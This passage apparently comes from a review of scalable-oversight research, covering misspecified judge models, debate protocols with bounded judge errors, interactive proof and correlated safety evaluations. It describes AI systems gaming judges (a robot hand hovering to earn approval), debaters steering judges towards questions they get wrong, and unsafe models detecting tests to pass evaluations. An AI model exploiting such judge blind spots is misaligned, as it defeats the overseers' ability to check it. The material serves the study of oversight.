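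### When the model of the judge is wrong

Choosing λ means assuming a theory of how judges err, and a mistaken theory can do more damage than the errors themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used the behavior of simulated people to infer what they wanted. Wrongly assuming the standard model, in which people choose well apart from random noise, harmed the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person crossing a grid looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes the person saw both rewards concludes that the small one is worth nearly as much as the large one.

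*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results about how accurate a model of a person must be to infer their rewards from their actions. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, for any model and any record of actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. The proof makes this person deviate from the model at exactly the actions on record. But if, roughly, making an option more rewarding never makes people less inclined to choose it, the expected squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves that upper limit.

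Hong and colleagues think the bad case is unlikely in practice because it is so contrived. Their experiments, some of which used records of real people's behaviour, support this view. The results concern people who demonstrate a task, so they apply to verdicts only by analogy. They are also less reassuring for oversight, where an AI system produces the outputs that judges see. Training favours outputs on which the model of the judge is wrong in the system's favour, so it can create some of the contrived conditions that the bad case requires.

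A developer can also overcorrect for a judge's bias. In an earlier example, judges' preference for detail raised the reward of detailed answers by 0.4, and strong training raised the share of such answers from 50 to 98 per cent. Suppose the developer knows about this bias but overestimates it at 0.7 and subtracts that amount from the reward of detailed answers. They now score 0.3 less than equally accurate short ones, and the same training cuts their share to about 5 per cent.

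### Modelling what the judge believes

A developer can also try to infer what a judge thought the system had done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a well-known failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the system learned to hover the hand there. If the developer knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

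In Lang and Forré's theory, the judge gives each feature of an output a value, and scores the output by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. In one of their examples, the judge overlooks a security flaw in code. Suppose working code is worth 2 to the judge and a security flaw −5. A working program with the flaw should score −3, but the judge gives it 2.

A learner that assumes the judge saw everything infers that flaws don't lower the score. A second learner, which accounts for the judge having missed the flaw, cannot yet infer anything about flaws, including whether the judge likes them. Now the judge reads another program of the same kind, notices the flaw and gives it −3. The second learner can work out that a flaw changes the score by −5, and can apply this to the program the judge misread. The first learner has two programs with the same features and scores of 2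 and −3, so it settles on the average, −0.5, and estimates that a flaw lowers the score by 2.5, half the true figure.

The method therefore needs judges to notice each kind of flaw only some of the time, as long as the developer knows when they did. The same should hold for errors about probability. If judges mark a report down when they realise that its three sources all rely on a single original source, the developer could apply that penalty to reports where judges missed this. If judges never notice a missing base rate, the method could not correct for that error.

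Lang and Forré prove that the developer doesn't need an exact model of the judge's beliefs. A richer model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and the verdicts are varied enough to determine its values. They suggest building one from a large language model, either by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier version of it, which might have the same blind spots as people. They call this part speculative and ran no experiments. An earlier version may well have different blind spots from people. Recent models solve simple base-rate problems that most people get wrong, so a model would have to imitate a judge who is worse at probability than it is.

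### Debate with a limited share of wrong answers

The methods described so far need a theory of which errors judges make. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that needs only a limit on how many errors judges make.

He starts from the usual theory of debate. A hard claim, such as that a large program is safe to release, breaks down into thousands of questions that a person can answer. Answering all of them would settle the claim but take too much work, so two AI systems argue over which ones matter and the judge answers only a few. The theory assumes that the full set of answers would lead to a safe conclusion, which might not be true if judges are systematically wrong about some of the questions.

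Irving instead makes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which. In his modified debate, one system, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

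If a false claim can win only because judges get certain questions wrong, and those questions make up no more than ε of the total, Bob can correct exactly those answers and win. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size, and the judges' real errors are one such set. The developer never has to find the errors, because Bob has a reason to look for them. However, a true claim can lose if every argument for it depends on a few answers, because Bob can overwrite those answers even when they are right.

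A list of all the questions Bob has picked could be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Each time a question comes up, Cliff says whether it is on the list and is then reset, so that his answers cannot depend on how the debate is going. To check that Cliff keeps to the limit, the developer asks him about a random sample of questions. If ε is 1 per cent, he should pick about 10 out of 1,000, so the developer would notice if he picked 30. Irving acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that Cliff needs to have thought through a great deal before the debate begins.

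### The questions debaters choose

The larger problem is that ε depends on which set of questions it is measured over. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters ask them, and the two sets could be very different.

If judges get 10,000 of a million ordinary questions wrong, their error rate is 1 per cent. But debaters trained to win have no reason to ask ordinary questions. Alice does best when the debate ends on a question that judges get wrong in her favour, such as whether the suspicious login in the earlier example is probably an intrusion. If training leads debaters to take nine in ten of their questions from those 10,000, judges will get at least 90 per cent of the debaters' questions wrong, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1 per cent.

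Under Irving's rule, the developer can measure ε against ordinary questions or against the questions asked in debates. If it uses ordinary questions, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers, which is enough to cover every mistake. But if only 2,000 of the million questions concern payment software, he may overwrite all of those too, and then no claim about payment software, true or false, can win. If the developer uses the questions asked in debates, Bob may overwrite 10 answers in every 1,000, which leaves at least 890 wrong. Raising ε to 90 per cent would cover most of the mistakes, but hardly any argument would still hold after that many changes.

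Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

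Dai also asked how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get better answers by using larger teams, more expertise and more time, and can then use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges err. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the method stops producing useful work and then lower it a little, an option that Irving said "isn't amazing".

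The first reply works only for errors that more effort or expertise would remove, and base-rate neglect is often not one of them. Establishing a low error rate also takes many good answers. To be 95 per cent confident that judges err on less than 1 per cent of questions, a developer would have to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes. The second reply sets ε low enough for the developer to still get useful work done. If useful work stops once ε reaches 2 per cent and judges are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the guarantee does not hold, and the procedure would not reveal this.

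Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. On this view, a debater can raise ε, so it is not a fixed property of the judges.

### Throwing out fragile arguments

Later debate protocols also penalize fragile arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument would fail if a few of its parts were wrong.

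Their main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. Ten such checks would find one about 95 per cent of the time. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rule lets him object instead that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

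The papers may themselves need breaking down. With three levels of this kind, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement falls to about 1 in 64, so around 190 repeated debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Checking everything would mean looking at 99 × 99 × 99 statements, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only through questions and answers.

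*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that robust conclusions can be checked without an opposing debater. Suppose a conclusion would stay the same even if 5 per cent of the human answers behind it were wrong. A system that reports a false conclusion must then have misreported more than 5 per cent of those answers. Asking people 60 of the questions again, chosen at random, would expose at least one false report about 95 per cent of the time. The full method also has to verify that the system asked the right questions. In general, no such shortcut exists for a conclusion that depends on every answer.

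Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random errors but not with errors that most people share, such as base-rate neglect, where a random recheck would confirm the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work of this type defines the correct answer by human judgement, so an error that everybody shares does not count as an error.

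That paper allows for mistakes by the judge, who puts a series of small checks to a single AI system, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. The developer supplies upper limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the judge gets a check wrong. Suppose that, after accounting for both, a false claim passes each check at most 60 per cent of the time and a true one passes 98 per cent of the time. At most 5 per cent of false claims and about 89 per cent of true ones would pass six checks. With ten checks, at most 0.6 per cent of false claims would pass, but the share of true claims passing would also fall, to about 82 per cent, because each extra check is another chance for a true claim to fail.

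These limits have to hold whatever the system does, so the system must not be able to steer the judge towards checks that people get wrong. The remedy is to choose some checks at random. To find out whether a conference schedule has conflicts, an organiser can pick one of its requirements at random and easily compare it with the records. Easy random checks are harder to find for claims about why a payment service failed or how probable an intrusion is.

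### Combining evidence about safety

All these protocols deal with wrong answers to individual questions. But a judge can answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the answers badly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen when developers use AI agents to assess whether the next AI system is safe. The assessment would have to combine many studies and account for how much they depend on one another.

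Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a new model is safe. The model then passes five safety evaluations, and each result is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not.

| How the five results are related | Odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Two separate findings, each reported more than once | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One finding reported five times | 4 to 1 | 80% |

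The chance that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 1,000 in the first row and 1 in 5 in the last, even though every evaluation is sound and the judge has read each one correctly.

Real studies would probably fall between these rows, because they share assumptions. Suppose a safe model passes each evaluation 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent, provided that models cannot tell they are being tested. If they can tell, an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one. With a 10 per cent chance that they can, five passes give odds of about 10 to 1 that the model is safe, or 91 per cent. Further evaluations that rely on the same assumption will never raise the odds above 10 to 1.

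Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to three sources: AI agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and concepts. Some dependence is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. But a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, an unsafe model might pass each of three evaluations half the time, with the number of passes always odd. Any two results would look independent, but the model would pass all three a quarter of the time, not the eighth expected if all three were independent. Three passes would therefore be only half as strong evidence of safety as they seem. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so fails at once.

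Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate does not handle this well because it was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. In a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and the conclusion depends on how the parts are related. Irving's rule lets Bob overwrite wrong answers, but here none of the answers about individual studies is wrong. Bob could attack the assumption that the studies are independent, but only if he knows what they share, and the judge would still have to work out how much the overlap matters. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants could not do that even with four numbers. A persuader with enough correlated signals can lead a judge who can't account for the overlap to almost any belief.

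An assessment based on fewer studies has less dependence to untangle, but if an AI agent chooses the studies, the developer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent distil a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would give reviewers less to read, but it would not remove an assumption shared by all the original studies, because a faithful summary would share it too. They also mention diagrams showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, a technique engineers have proposed for safety cases. These diagrams can include only the connections somebody has noticed.

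### Tests with people

Researchers have tested very little of this with human judges. People have judged many debates, including those run by Carro and colleagues, but under ordinary rules, with nobody allowed to overwrite their answers. The work by Irving, by Li and colleagues, by Chen and colleagues, and by Lang and Forré is theoretical. The experiments that varied λ used simulated verdicts, and those on interactive proof used a second language model as the judge.

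Several of these protocols assume that judges can assess an argument one small piece at a time, and the nearest test with people concerns that assumption. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking a claim into small questions evidently does not guarantee a low ε.

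Researchers could measure the main difficulty with Irving's proposal. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight on tasks that experts can check and other people cannot, so the correct answers would be available. Non-expert judges could answer a random sample of questions from such a field, then questions chosen by trained debaters. If they were wrong on 5 per cent of the first set and 40 per cent of the second, a developer who had set ε from the random sample would have underestimated the error rate in its debates by a factor of eight.
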